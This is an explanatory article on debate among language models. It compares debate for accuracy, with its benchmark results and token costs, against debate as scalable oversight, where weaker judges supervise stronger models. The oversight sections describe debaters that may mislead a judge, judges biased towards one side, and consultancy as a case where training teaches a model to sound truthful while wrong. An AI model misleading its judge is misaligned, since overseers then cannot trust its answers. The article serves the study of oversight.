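# Debate among language models for better answers and debate as oversight

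## Two procedures called debate

In research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, debate means having two or more models exchange arguments about a question before an answer is chosen. The term covers two procedures. In debate for accuracy, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own to produce a final group answer. In debate for oversight, two models argue before a judge weaker than they are, and developers use the judge's verdict to supervise them. Debate for oversight is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided.

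Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as oversight at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and the paper's title has become the procedure's usual name. Debate for accuracy, mostly known as multi-agent debate, came five years later. Du, Li and colleagues had copies of the model behind ChatGPT comment on one another's arithmetic, biographies and chess moves in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023).

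### One problem, two debates

A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595.

Du and colleagues use this problem to illustrate their procedure with two agents. An agent is one model instance that takes part in debate for accuracy. Agent 1 unnecessarily writes *x* for the number of rubies, calculates the emeralds as 2(*x* − 35), and settles on *x* = 40 by trial and error, for a total of 225. Agent 2 solves the problem directly and gets 595. Each agent then reads the other's solution. Agent 1 corrects the number of rubies to 140 but still wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds, calculating them as 2 × 140 − 35 = 245, and gets a total of 560. Agent 2 stays at 595. After one more exchange, both answer 595.

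In its last message, Agent 1 agrees with the agent that found 595, using the same words Agent 2 had used one exchange earlier, but does not recalculate the number of emeralds. The transcript doesn't show whether Agent 1 had found its error or was conforming, which means changing an answer because others gave a different one rather than because of their reasons.

The oversight version of the same problem is an invented example. Debater A defends 595 and debater B defends 560, before a judge who would not trust their own attempt at the whole sum. A opens with 175 + 140 + 280, and B with 175 + 140 + 245. They agree on the diamonds and rubies, so they dispute only whether there are 280 emeralds or 245. A points to the word "twice" in the problem and objects that B has subtracted 35 a second time. B must justify that subtraction from the text, but nothing there supports it. A judge who can double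 140 can then rule for A without working out the total.

Checking one line instead of the total saves no effort when the chest holds only three kinds of gem. With a warehouse inventory of ten thousand lines, the judge could still rule on one disputed line but would have no hope of checking the total. Whether debaters will narrow real disputes to a line the judge can check is an open empirical question, and the method depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

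### How each procedure runs

In debate for accuracy, Du and colleagues use several copies of one model, three in most of their experiments. Each copy, or agent, first answers the question alone. A script then shows each agent the other agents' answers and instructs it to write an updated answer, and repeats this step with the updated answers. No agent is assigned a side to defend. The wording of the instruction can affect how readily agents change their answers. One version presents the other answers as "additional advice", while another tells the agent to update "based off the opinion of other agents". The agents may still disagree at the end, so the procedure needs a way to pick an answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), which uses the same procedure, takes a majority vote over the final answers.

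A round is one exchange in which every participant speaks or revises once, but researchers count rounds differently. Ferreira and colleagues count the initial, independent answers as round one, while Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, start counting after those answers. Nine answers from three agents are therefore three rounds by the first count and two by the second, so the number of answers is often the safer unit.

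Irving and colleagues give the rules of debate for oversight in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question. (A debater is a model that argues before a judge.)
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge, a human or a model, reads the whole exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its probability of winning.

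Supervision happens in step 5, where the verdict serves as a reward in training. After training, the debate can be dropped, and the model answers a user's question directly, as in step 2. Many experiments do not include training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, prompt existing models to play the roles and measure how often the judge picks the right answer, as a stand-in for the quality of the training signal.

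Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people as well as between models and scored both the debaters and the judge. A debater's score is log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally puts on that debater's answer. The judge's score is log₂ *p*\* − 0.05*t*, where *p*\* is the probability the judge puts on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. Suppose the judge of the treasure-chest debate asks for two further rounds and ends at 80% for 595, the correct answer. Debater A scores log₂ 0.8, about −0.32, and debater B scores log₂ 0.2, about −2.32. The judge scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. If 560 had been correct, the judge would have scored −2.42, but the debaters' scores would have been the same. Because a debater's score depends on what the judge believes and not on which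 answer is correct, any pressure towards honesty has to come from the opponent.

| | Debate for accuracy | Debate for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A better answer | A reliable verdict with which to supervise stronger models |
| Who decides | The agents themselves, by consensus or a vote (some versions add a judge) | A weaker judge, human or model |
| Assigned stances | Usually none; agents may keep or change any answer | Usually opposed, though some versions leave the choice to the debaters |
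| Reward for each participant | None in the basic procedure; agents only receive an instruction to update | Debaters: convincing the judge. Judge: being right |
| Assumed honesty | Yes; agents may be wrong but are trying to be right | No; either debater may mislead |
| What researchers measure | Accuracy of the group's final answer | Accuracy of the judge and, with training, the behaviour of the debaters |
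| Proper baseline | A vote over equally many independent answers | The judge hearing one model alone, and the judge with no help at all |

### What makes a debate a case of oversight

Some published methods have features from both columns. A debate counts as oversight when a judge who cannot fully check the answer must supervise models that may mislead. Having opposing sides or a judge is not enough.

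*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) uses debate to improve accuracy, although its setup resembles a courtroom. An affirmative debater faces a negative debater who is instructed to disagree, and a judge can end the debate or, when the rounds run out, extract a solution from it. The judge's job is to help produce the answer, even in the runs where it is a weaker model than the debaters. Both debaters' instructions include the statement that "our objective is to find the correct answer", the researchers score the final translation or arithmetic answer, and nobody uses the verdict to reward or correct a debater.

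Conversely, a procedure can be oversight even when the models don't take opposing sides. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Even if the critic agrees, a weaker model must then label the solution correct or incorrect, and the paper examines whether such labels could serve as a reward for the stronger model. The original rules of Irving and colleagues also allow both debaters to open with the same answer.

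Debates are harder to classify when the judge is no weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues include runs in which one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fills every role and all participants see the same material. These runs follow the format of debate as oversight, but by the researchers' own account they show little about scalable oversight, since the judge has no stronger party to supervise.

In debate as oversight, the possibility that a debater will mislead matters as much as the difficulty of checking its answer. Michael and colleagues describe their debaters as unreliable experts, who have access to the truth but may not report it accurately. Debate for accuracy treats every answer as an honest attempt that the other agents can learn from, although an agent may be confidently mistaken, as Agent 1 was.

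Researchers in both lines of work have noticed the difference. Du and colleagues contrast their method with the 2018 proposal, in which humans assess the debate and determine safety. Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) draws much the same distinction between "debate for oversight" and "debate for answer generation".

### Why a judge cannot check the answer

Experimenters have to build the judge's weakness into their set-up, and they do this in two ways. One is an information gap, where the debaters can see material, such as a source text, that the judge cannot. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters have read. The judge sees the question, two candidate answers, the arguments and any passages the debaters quote, and a software tool marks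 the quotations that really occur in the story. Michael and colleagues also hide the stories from the judge, and they cap the quotations so that a round exposes at most 1.8% of an average story. Without a limit of this kind, the debaters could eventually quote the whole story, and the gap would disappear.

The alternative is a capability gap, where the debaters reason better or know more than the judge, though all see the same material. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and withhold no documents. Their judges are people without expertise in the topics, or less capable models such as Llama-3.1-8B. The size of such a gap is hard to quantify. Carro and colleagues infer it from the models' places on benchmark leaderboards, which they acknowledge is a limited measure.

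A debater has to help the judge in different ways depending on whether the judge has less information or less capability. A judge who lacks the story may need only the right sentence from it, whereas a judge who has the full text needs help seeing what follows from it. Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run differences between people and superhuman systems to include reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and they argue that experiments should reflect this. If they are right, a capability gap models the eventual problem more closely, although an information gap is much easier to create and control.

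### What each kind of debate has to beat

The simplest alternative to debate for improving accuracy is majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers produced without any exchange between agents. If three agents answer the treasure-chest problem with 225, 595 and 595, the vote yields 595.

Self-consistency is majority voting with a single model, which is sampled many times on the same question. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with a word problem about a woman who sells her spare eggs. Two of three sampled solutions reach $18 by different routes and the third contains a mistake, so the method returns $18. For sampled answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ, it returns the answer *a* that maximises the count Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*), where the indicator 1(·) equals one when the two answers match and zero otherwise.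 The hypothesis is that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree in their final answers more than faulty ones do. Voting requires answers that can be matched, so Du and colleagues leave it out of their biography task, where two biographies of the same person are never simply equal.

A fair test also has to give each method an equal budget, which can be measured in model answers or in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Three agents who each answer once and revise twice produce nine answers. Huang and colleagues object that comparing such a debate with a vote over three answers gives debate three times as many attempts. Ferreira and colleagues therefore compare a debate among three agents over three rounds with a majority vote over nine independent answers. Even this comparison favors debate. Both methods write about the same number of tokens, but debating agents must also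 reread one another's answers in every round, so debate uses 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Readers therefore have to check whether "equal budget" means equal numbers of answers or equal computation.

Debate for oversight needs other baselines, because the question there is whether the judge decides better. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer to a judge, who in most versions may question it. A consultant assigned to defend 560 could tell the judge that there are 245 emeralds, with no opponent to object. Michael and colleagues, who devised the baseline, assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They intend it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, this method teaches the model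 to sound truthful even when its answer is wrong.

Consultancy is a rather easy baseline to beat because the consultant can be forced to argue for a false answer, as Kenton and colleagues concede. They also examine open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose, to measure how much a protocol would amplify the stronger model's existing mistakes. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy as their main baseline because it does not handicap the consultant by making it defend answers it would not endorse.

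Testing whether the judge gains anything from listening to debaters requires a comparison with direct answering, in which the judge answers without help from a stronger model. Beating consultancy would not show this. Khan and colleagues call the unaided judge the naive judge, and it sees the question and the two candidate answers but neither the story nor any argument. The baseline also helps detect contamination, since a judge that does well without the story may have seen it in its training data. Carro and colleagues make the same comparison by recording each judge's answer before and after the debate. Elasky and colleagues use "direct QA" differently, to mean that a model solves the task from scratch, which measures how hard the task is. Their nearest equivalent to an unaided judge sees the problem and the proposed solution but no further argument.

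## The case for letting models discuss their answers

A majority vote can only return an answer that some agent has already given. It also discards the reasoning behind each answer, so a careful derivation counts for no more than a guess. Supporters of debate for accuracy think an agent that reads another's reasoning may find a mistake in it, or in its own, and write a better answer than any of the original answers.

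Du and colleagues compare debate among language models to a student working out the area of a triangle by two methods. The student grows more confident if the results agree and rechecks the assumptions behind each method if they differ. A biographer whose sources give different dates for the same event has to do much the same.

### The 2023 results

Du and colleagues ran their tests on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, mainly with three agents and two rounds of debate. The method needs no training and no access to the model's internals, so anyone who can send prompts to a model can use it.

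The arithmetic questions were expressions to evaluate, such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. The grade-school problems came from GSM8K, a standard collection of word problems, and the exam questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. For the biographies, the model had to list the achievements of well-known computer scientists. In one chess task it had to give a good move, and in the other a legal one. The researchers also tried a single agent, a vote, and reflection, in which one agent criticises and revises its own answer.

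| Task | Test items | One agent | Reflection | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 100 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| Grade-school maths (%) | 100 | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Good chess moves (chess program's score) | 300 | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.1 ± 11.9 | 102.2 ± 6.2 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |
| Biographies (%) | 524 people | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | not run | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
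| MMLU (%) | 100 | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | not run | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Legal chess moves (%) | 100 | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | not run | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

Debate scored highest on all six tasks, but some of its leads are much more reliable than others. Most of the error bars on the 100-question tests are about the size expected from chance alone. For a model that gets 77 of 100 questions right, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 100), or 4.2 percentage points. Debate's four-point lead over voting on grade-school maths could therefore easily be due to chance. Its 12.8-point lead over voting in arithmetic is about two and a half times the combined standard error of the two scores, and its 7.8-point lead over a single agent on biographies is about as reliable. On MMLU, its 7.2-point lead over a single agent is only slightly larger than the combined standard error of 6.6 points.

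The comparison with voting is also uneven, because the vote counted three answers while the debating agents wrote at least six. The researchers did not run a vote on the three factual tasks, although MMLU answers, unlike biographies, are easy to count because each is one of four letters.

These scores are now of historical interest. In the 2026 tests by Ferreira and colleagues, even small models already scored about as high as possible on arithmetic, so debate could not improve their results. Du and colleagues' explanations for the gains remain more relevant.

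### Why another agent's answer might help

Copies of one model often make different mistakes because each picks its words partly at random. Du and colleagues saw the most variation in answers where the model was uncertain. A copy that has made a mistake therefore has a fair chance of debating one that hasn't.

The agent must then recognise which answer is better. Du and colleagues make every agent responsible for verifying the other responses as well as refining its own. This assumes that checking a solution is easier than producing one, which they neither defend nor test. The assumption is plausible for a sum whose steps are all written out, but their transcripts give it mixed support. One problem asks how much laundry a hotel with 80 rooms produces if each room has two sheets, one comforter, twice as many pillowcases as sheets and twice as many towels as pillowcases. The first agent correctly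 counts 15 items per room, for a total of 1,200. The second counts only two pillowcases and four towels, and gets 720. The first agent then writes that its peer had the right number of items per room and went wrong only in the multiplication, when in fact the peer had miscounted the items and multiplied correctly. The second agent still switches to 1,200, this time listing four pillowcases and eight towels, so the group reaches the right answer.

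A stronger argument for discussion is that it can produce a correct answer when every model starts out wrong, which a vote on their initial answers cannot do. In one example, ChatGPT and Google's Bard calculate how long Carla needs to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. ChatGPT adds 40 minutes for the first attempt, 20 for the restart and 60 for the remaining 120 GB to get 120 minutes, but Carla must download the whole file again. Bard's solution includes the 100 minutes for the full file and the need to start over, but then subtracts part of the file and reaches 100 minutes, which is also wrong. After receiving Bard's solution, ChatGPT adds 40, 20 and 100 to get the correct answer, 160 minutes.

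Du and colleagues report many such recoveries but don't count them, and ChatGPT might have corrected itself on a second attempt without Bard's help. In a much larger experiment with 23 models, Ferreira and colleagues counted more changes from wrong answers to right ones than the reverse. When the majority of first answers was wrong, teams of different models overturned it 63.7% of the time, and teams of identical models 42.9%. A vote over those first answers would have been wrong every time. Most of the repairs happened in the first exchange. So discussion does repair errors, but in the same experiment a vote over nine fresh answers did as well as nine answers written in debate.

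Discussion may also filter out facts that a model is likely to have invented. Du and colleagues found that agents expressed high confidence in every answer when asked directly, but in debate they quickly gave up claims on which the copies had disagreed. They were very hard to persuade when all copies had given the same answer. The researchers suggest that how easily a model is persuaded could therefore be used to measure how sure it is. In the biographies, agents tended to drop dates and institutions on which they disagreed.

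The way the researchers scored the biographies may favor this habit. They had ChatGPT judge whether each biography was consistent with a list of true facts about the scientist from Wikipedia, and ignored the facts for which it answered "uncertain". A biography that leaves out a doubtful date may therefore avoid the penalty for a wrong one and lose nothing for the omission. The scoring also misses false statements about anything not on the list, as the researchers acknowledge. The 73.8% is better evidence that debate removes errors than that it produces fuller biographies.

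### More agents, more rounds and more stubborn agents

Du and colleagues found that, with two rounds of debate, accuracy on arithmetic rose steadily as they added agents. With three agents, accuracy rose with each round up to the fourth and then levelled off. Larger groups produced more text than the model could read, so with five or more agents the researchers had ChatGPT summarise the other agents' answers first. Summaries worked better than the full answers, perhaps because the models tended to concentrate on the most recent text in a long debate.

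Agents also did better when they were slower to give way. Of the two instructions quoted earlier, the one that presents the other answers as "additional advice" made agents keep their own solutions for longer. They took more rounds to agree but got more answers right. Du and colleagues found the agents rather agreeable by default and suspect that training on human preferences is the cause. If discussion worked only by spreading the most common answer, holding out for longer should have delayed agreement without improving the answers.

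Variety among the agents also seemed to help. Telling the three copies to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%, although on 100 questions that is a difference of about three answers. On 20 grade-school problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two solved 17 when they debated. Twenty problems are too few to be conclusive, but later researchers took up the idea of mixing models.

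### A debater assigned to disagree

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues observe that once a model is confident in an answer, it produces no new ideas when asked to reflect on it, even if the answer is wrong. They call this "Degeneration-of-Thought". To measure it, they put models through five rounds of either reflection or debate and recorded by hand how often each step contradicted the one before. Models reflecting alone rarely contradicted themselves.

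The proposed remedy is the courtroom-like setup described earlier, in which the affirmative debater answers first and the negative debater has to object.

One of their puzzles shows what the negative side can add. A circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius, and the model must say how many times the small circle turns. The answer is four, because the centre of the small circle travels along a circle of radius 4*r*, where *r* is the small circle's radius, and so covers 8π*r* at 2π*r* per turn. The model answered three, the ratio of the two circumferences, and reflection only made it more certain. In the debate, the negative side objected that the trip around the large circle itself adds a turn, and the judge accepted four.

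On 200 puzzles of this kind, each with a tempting wrong answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% unaided, 27.5% with reflection, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 51.0% unaided. The debate result fits the theory well. If most samples give the same wrong answer, a vote over them will choose it, but an agent told to object has some chance of avoiding it.

The second test was to translate Chinese sentences that are misleading when read literally. One says that an army "ate up" an enemy division, meaning that it destroyed the division. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both translated this literally, while debate between copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo produced "Eliminate an enemy division." For sentences with an ambiguous word, professional translators rated the output 3.14 out of 5 from the plain model, 3.43 after reflection and 3.78 after debate. Debate added little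 on sentences where the context settles an ambiguous structure, with ratings of 3.57, 3.63 and 3.67.

Liang and colleagues also found that debaters did worse when told to disagree on every point than when told that they need not fully agree. Running every debate for a fixed number of rounds lowered quality compared with letting the judge stop it. The translators' ratings fell from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four, whereas Du and colleagues had found that extra agents helped. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to longer transcripts, in which the models lost track of earlier arguments. Du and colleagues had condensed the answers in their larger groups, which may account for the difference.

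Although this setup resembles a courtroom, it is debate for accuracy, because the judge helps to produce the answer. When GPT-4 played all three roles, the judge chose the negative side 124 times and the affirmative side 67 times. Liang and colleagues believe this preference contributes to the gains, since the affirmative side tends to state the tempting wrong answer, but the same bias would be a defect in a supervisor. The judge also favoured whichever debater ran on the same model as itself. To limit that bias, the researchers recommend using one model for every role or a different model for each. Debate for oversight can't use one model for every role, because the judge has to be weaker than the debaters.

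### Discussion among different models

Telling copies of a model to disagree doesn't give any of them knowledge that the others lack. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) therefore uses three different models: ChatGPT, Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then sees everyone's answers, with identical ones grouped together, along with the explanations and confidence scores. The prompt also contains a few worked examples in which a human explanation led one of the other models to correct a wrong answer, meant to show each model what kind of argument can change the others' answers. The discussion stops as soon as all three agree, or after three rounds.

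The team's answer comes from a weighted vote. If agent *i* gives answer *a*ᵢ with confidence *p*ᵢ, the team returns the answer *a* that maximises

Σᵢ *f*(*p*ᵢ) · 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*),

which is the self-consistency formula with a weight on each vote. The function *f* adjusts the stated confidence, because models tend to overstate it. Suppose two agents in the treasure-chest problem answer 560 with adjusted weights of 0.3 each, and the third answers 595 with a weight of 0.8. The team answers 595, although a simple majority would have chosen 560.

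On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, ReConcile reached 79.0%, while the best debate among copies of one model reached 71.3%. On questions about dates, the scores were 86.7% and 75.3%. Each test used 100 questions, and the published error bars reflect repeated runs on the same questions, so they don't include variation from the choice of questions. However, Chen and colleagues found similar trends on the full versions of both tests.

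Removing one component at a time showed how much each contributed. Replacing the three models with three copies of ChatGPT caused the largest drop, lowering accuracy on StrategyQA from 79.0% to 72.2%. Accuracy was 74.5% without the convincing examples, 76.7% without the grouping, and 77.7% without the confidence estimates. The confidence-weighted vote, the most distinctive part of the design, therefore contributed the least.

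Variety among the three models would help even a vote without discussion, but the scores by round separate the two effects. Before any discussion, a weighted vote of the models was right on 74.3% of the StrategyQA questions. This rose to 77.0% after one round and 79.0% after two, and was 78.7% after three. Two or three rounds of discussion therefore added four to five points beyond the benefit of combining models. ChatGPT's own accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.0%.

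Chen and colleagues also controlled for compute more carefully than Du and colleagues had. They gave self-consistency the same average number of model calls as ReConcile, and ReConcile still scored higher, even when self-consistency used nine samples per question. But they drew those samples from ChatGPT alone. On the date questions, ChatGPT scored 69.3% with self-consistency, while Claude 2 scored 78.7% with a single answer, so part of ReConcile's advantage there comes from including Claude 2. A vote over nine answers spread across the three models would have been a harder test.

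Discussion with weaker models can improve a stronger model's answers. When GPT-4 joined a group of weaker models, the group scored 87.7% on StrategyQA, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4 alone and 83.7% for the best debate among copies of one model.

### Tasks without answers to count

For all these tasks except translation and biography, voting is an alternative that takes less compute. Voting also can't be used for stories, essays and research ideas. A model can pick the best of several drafts, but picking doesn't improve any of them, so discussion should help most with open-ended work.

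Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, tested debate on scientific ideas, argumentative essays, practical problem-solving and general creative writing. Five copies of a small open model each wrote a draft and revised it twice after reading the others, and a judge running on the same model picked the best result. For comparison, the judge also picked from five drafts written independently. A much larger model rated the outputs out of 100. With Qwen3-8B, debate scored 74.0 on scientific ideas and 80.6 on essays, compared with 67.2 and 74.2 for picking from independent drafts, and 69.7 and 74.7 for a single model that kept refining its own draft. With Gemma-3-12B, debate beat both alternatives on all four tasks, though sometimes by less than a point.

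These are the clearest recent results in favour of discussion, but they have weaknesses. One familiar weakness is that debate produced fifteen drafts and revisions for each prompt, while the judge in the comparison condition chose among five. Another is that the ratings come from a model, which might rate conventional polish above originality. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues asked three people to compare 120 pairs of outputs. The model's ratings matched the human majority in 81% of cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

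Debate improved individual pieces but made them more alike. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times on one prompt, the five results resembled each other more than five results from a single model did. Their measure of variety runs from 1, when all five outputs are identical, to 5, when they are entirely distinct. For scientific ideas from Gemma, debate lowered it from 2.69 to 2.44. Within each run, the agents move towards whatever most of them wrote first, and since every run starts from the same model, the runs end with similar results. This is a problem for someone collecting research ideas, though it may not matter to someone who wants one good essay.

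The same researchers propose a version called Creative-MAD, which gives each agent a lasting style of thinking, such as emotional or analogical, and shows it only the two drafts least like its own. This raised the Gemma figure to 3.51 with almost no loss of quality. People found its outputs more varied than those of ordinary debate on 35 of 40 prompts.

Not every open-ended task shows a benefit from discussion. When *Debate or Vote* (2025) tested summarisation, scores stayed almost flat from one round to the next. The test used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, so it can miss improvements that don't bring the text closer to the reference. Summaries also leave less room for new ideas than stories do. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that a finding that discussion adds nothing to factual answers need not carry over to creative work, because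 a factual answer falls into one of a few categories while the quality of creative work varies continuously.

### Discussion in laboratories' own systems

AI companies have built discussion into several systems, mostly for research and investigation. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system generates ideas partly through simulated scientific debates, then compares them in a tournament and revises them. Across 203 research goals, the tournament ratings kept rising with more computation, although the system produced those ratings itself. Outside experts compared proposals on 11 biomedical problems without knowing which system had written them, and preferred Co-Scientist's. Neither result isolates the contribution of debate, but a narrower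 test does. When the ranking component argued out each comparison as a scientific debate, it ranked hypotheses better, and the order in which they were presented affected its rankings less.

Microsoft's medical system assigns five roles to a single model. One "doctor" keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one challenges the leading diagnosis, one monitors costs and one checks for consistency. They deliberate in a "Chain of Debate" before each step. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested the system on 304 difficult published cases in which it had to request every test result. OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed 78.6% correctly, with medical costs averaging $7,850 per case. With the panel, it reached 79.9% at $2,397, or 85.5% at $7,184 when set for maximum accuracy. The panel also estimated the cost of tests and combined several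 model responses, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the debate.

Developers give reasons for such designs that resemble Liang and colleagues' diagnosis of fixation. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which describes a system for automating research, argues that a lone agent tends to confirm its own hypotheses because nothing gives it a reason to refute them. The system instead uses a panel with an innovator, a pragmatist and a contrarian, followed by a second panel that disputes the results of the experiments. In an example from Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a guide to running several copies of the company's coding agent together, a user whose app exits after a single message asks for five agents to investigate rival explanations and try to disprove one another's. Anthropic calls the debate structure "the key mechanism here", because an investigator who has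 explored one theory will be biased towards it afterwards. The feature is experimental and off by default, and the guide warns that teams use far more tokens than a single agent.

xAI goes further and sells discussion as a service. According to xAI's *Multi Agent*, updated in November 2026, either four or sixteen agents "discuss and collaborate" on a query, and a leader combines their findings into one answer. Elon Musk had made a similar point about an earlier xAI system, Grok 4 Heavy. Its agents settle on the best answer by "comparing notes" and not by majority vote, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports.

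Some of these systems may be closer to a division of labour than to debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies, found no agreed definition of debate, and proposed one. The agents must work on the same task and be able to put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. Passing along the results of separate subtasks doesn't count. Anthropic's debugging example meets this definition. xAI's guide also describes agents that specialise in searching, analysing or synthesising, but doesn't specify whether they revise their answers after reading one another's. Neither company's guide compares discussion with the same number of agents working alone, so the guides are stronger evidence that developers find the idea useful than that the discussion itself helps.

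## The case that voting explains the gains

Those guides don't compare agents that discuss a question with the same number of agents that don't. Researchers began making that comparison within months of the first debate results. Huang and colleagues repeated Du and colleagues' grade-school maths experiment with the same model, prompts and number of agents, but used all 1,319 test problems instead of 100. They also compared the debate with a vote that used the same number of answers.

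| Answers per problem | Debate (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate improved on that, but voting improved on it more. Adding three more independent answers raised voting's accuracy by almost three points, while a second exchange did not improve debate's accuracy. With this many problems, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the gap between voting and debate at nine answers is much larger than chance would likely produce.

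*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) suggests why extra rounds of debate stop improving answers. Answers became less varied with each round, but not when a model was sampled repeatedly instead. An agent that has read a wrong answer may settle on it, whereas a fresh sample isn't influenced by earlier answers.

Two larger comparisons followed. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) found that debate systems did not reliably beat voting and were very sensitive to their settings, including how much debaters were told to agree. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) extracted the scores from both papers. In the 2023 paper, debate averaged the same as a single answer and 2.1 percentage points below voting. In the 2025 paper, it averaged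 5.8 points below a single answer and 7.3 below voting. Debate beat voting in about one comparison in five in each paper.

Neither paper held tokens equal, but that matters less than it seems because, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, the two possible conclusions need different evidence. Showing that discussion helps requires debate to beat a vote that used at least as many resources, while showing that it doesn't help only requires a vote to match debate without using more. A vote that wins with fewer tokens is therefore good evidence against debate, but a debate that beats such a vote proves little.

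### What it costs to read

The extra cost of reading other agents' answers can be calculated. Suppose the question takes *c* tokens and an answer takes *ℓ*, so that one independent answer costs *c* + *ℓ*. In a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds, with the first answers counted as round one, the agents write *KT* answers. From the second round on, each agent also reads *K* − 1 answers by others. Dividing the total by the cost of one independent answer gives the number of votes the same tokens would buy:

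*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*, where *r* = *ℓ*/(*c* + *ℓ*).

If questions and answers are equally long, *r* is ½. Three agents over three rounds then use as many tokens as 9 + 6 = 15 independent answers, and ten agents over three rounds use as many as 30 + 90 = 120. The number of tokens written grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the number read grows roughly with the square of that number. Debates that carry the whole transcript forward use even more tokens. Providers usually charge less for tokens read than for tokens written, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens.

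Reading other agents' messages can also leave less room for reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) models an agent with a fixed window of tokens that must hold both its own reasoning and the messages it reads. With *n* agents and messages of *m* tokens each, the messages take up (*n* − 1)*m* tokens. If more reasoning always helps and the messages contribute nothing, a vote can't do worse than a debate in the same window. Debate can do better only if the messages raise the agent's ability by more than the lost reasoning would have.

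### Five answers before and after discussion

The most cited comparison takes a debate apart. In *Debate or Vote*, five copies of a model first answer alone, and a vote over those answers is compared with a vote after they have debated. The seven tests cover arithmetic, grade-school maths, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and guessing which of two responses people preferred. These are the average scores:

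| | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Debate scored lower than voting even though it used more answers, since each round added five more. With Qwen, the group scored lower than a single agent after three rounds of debate.

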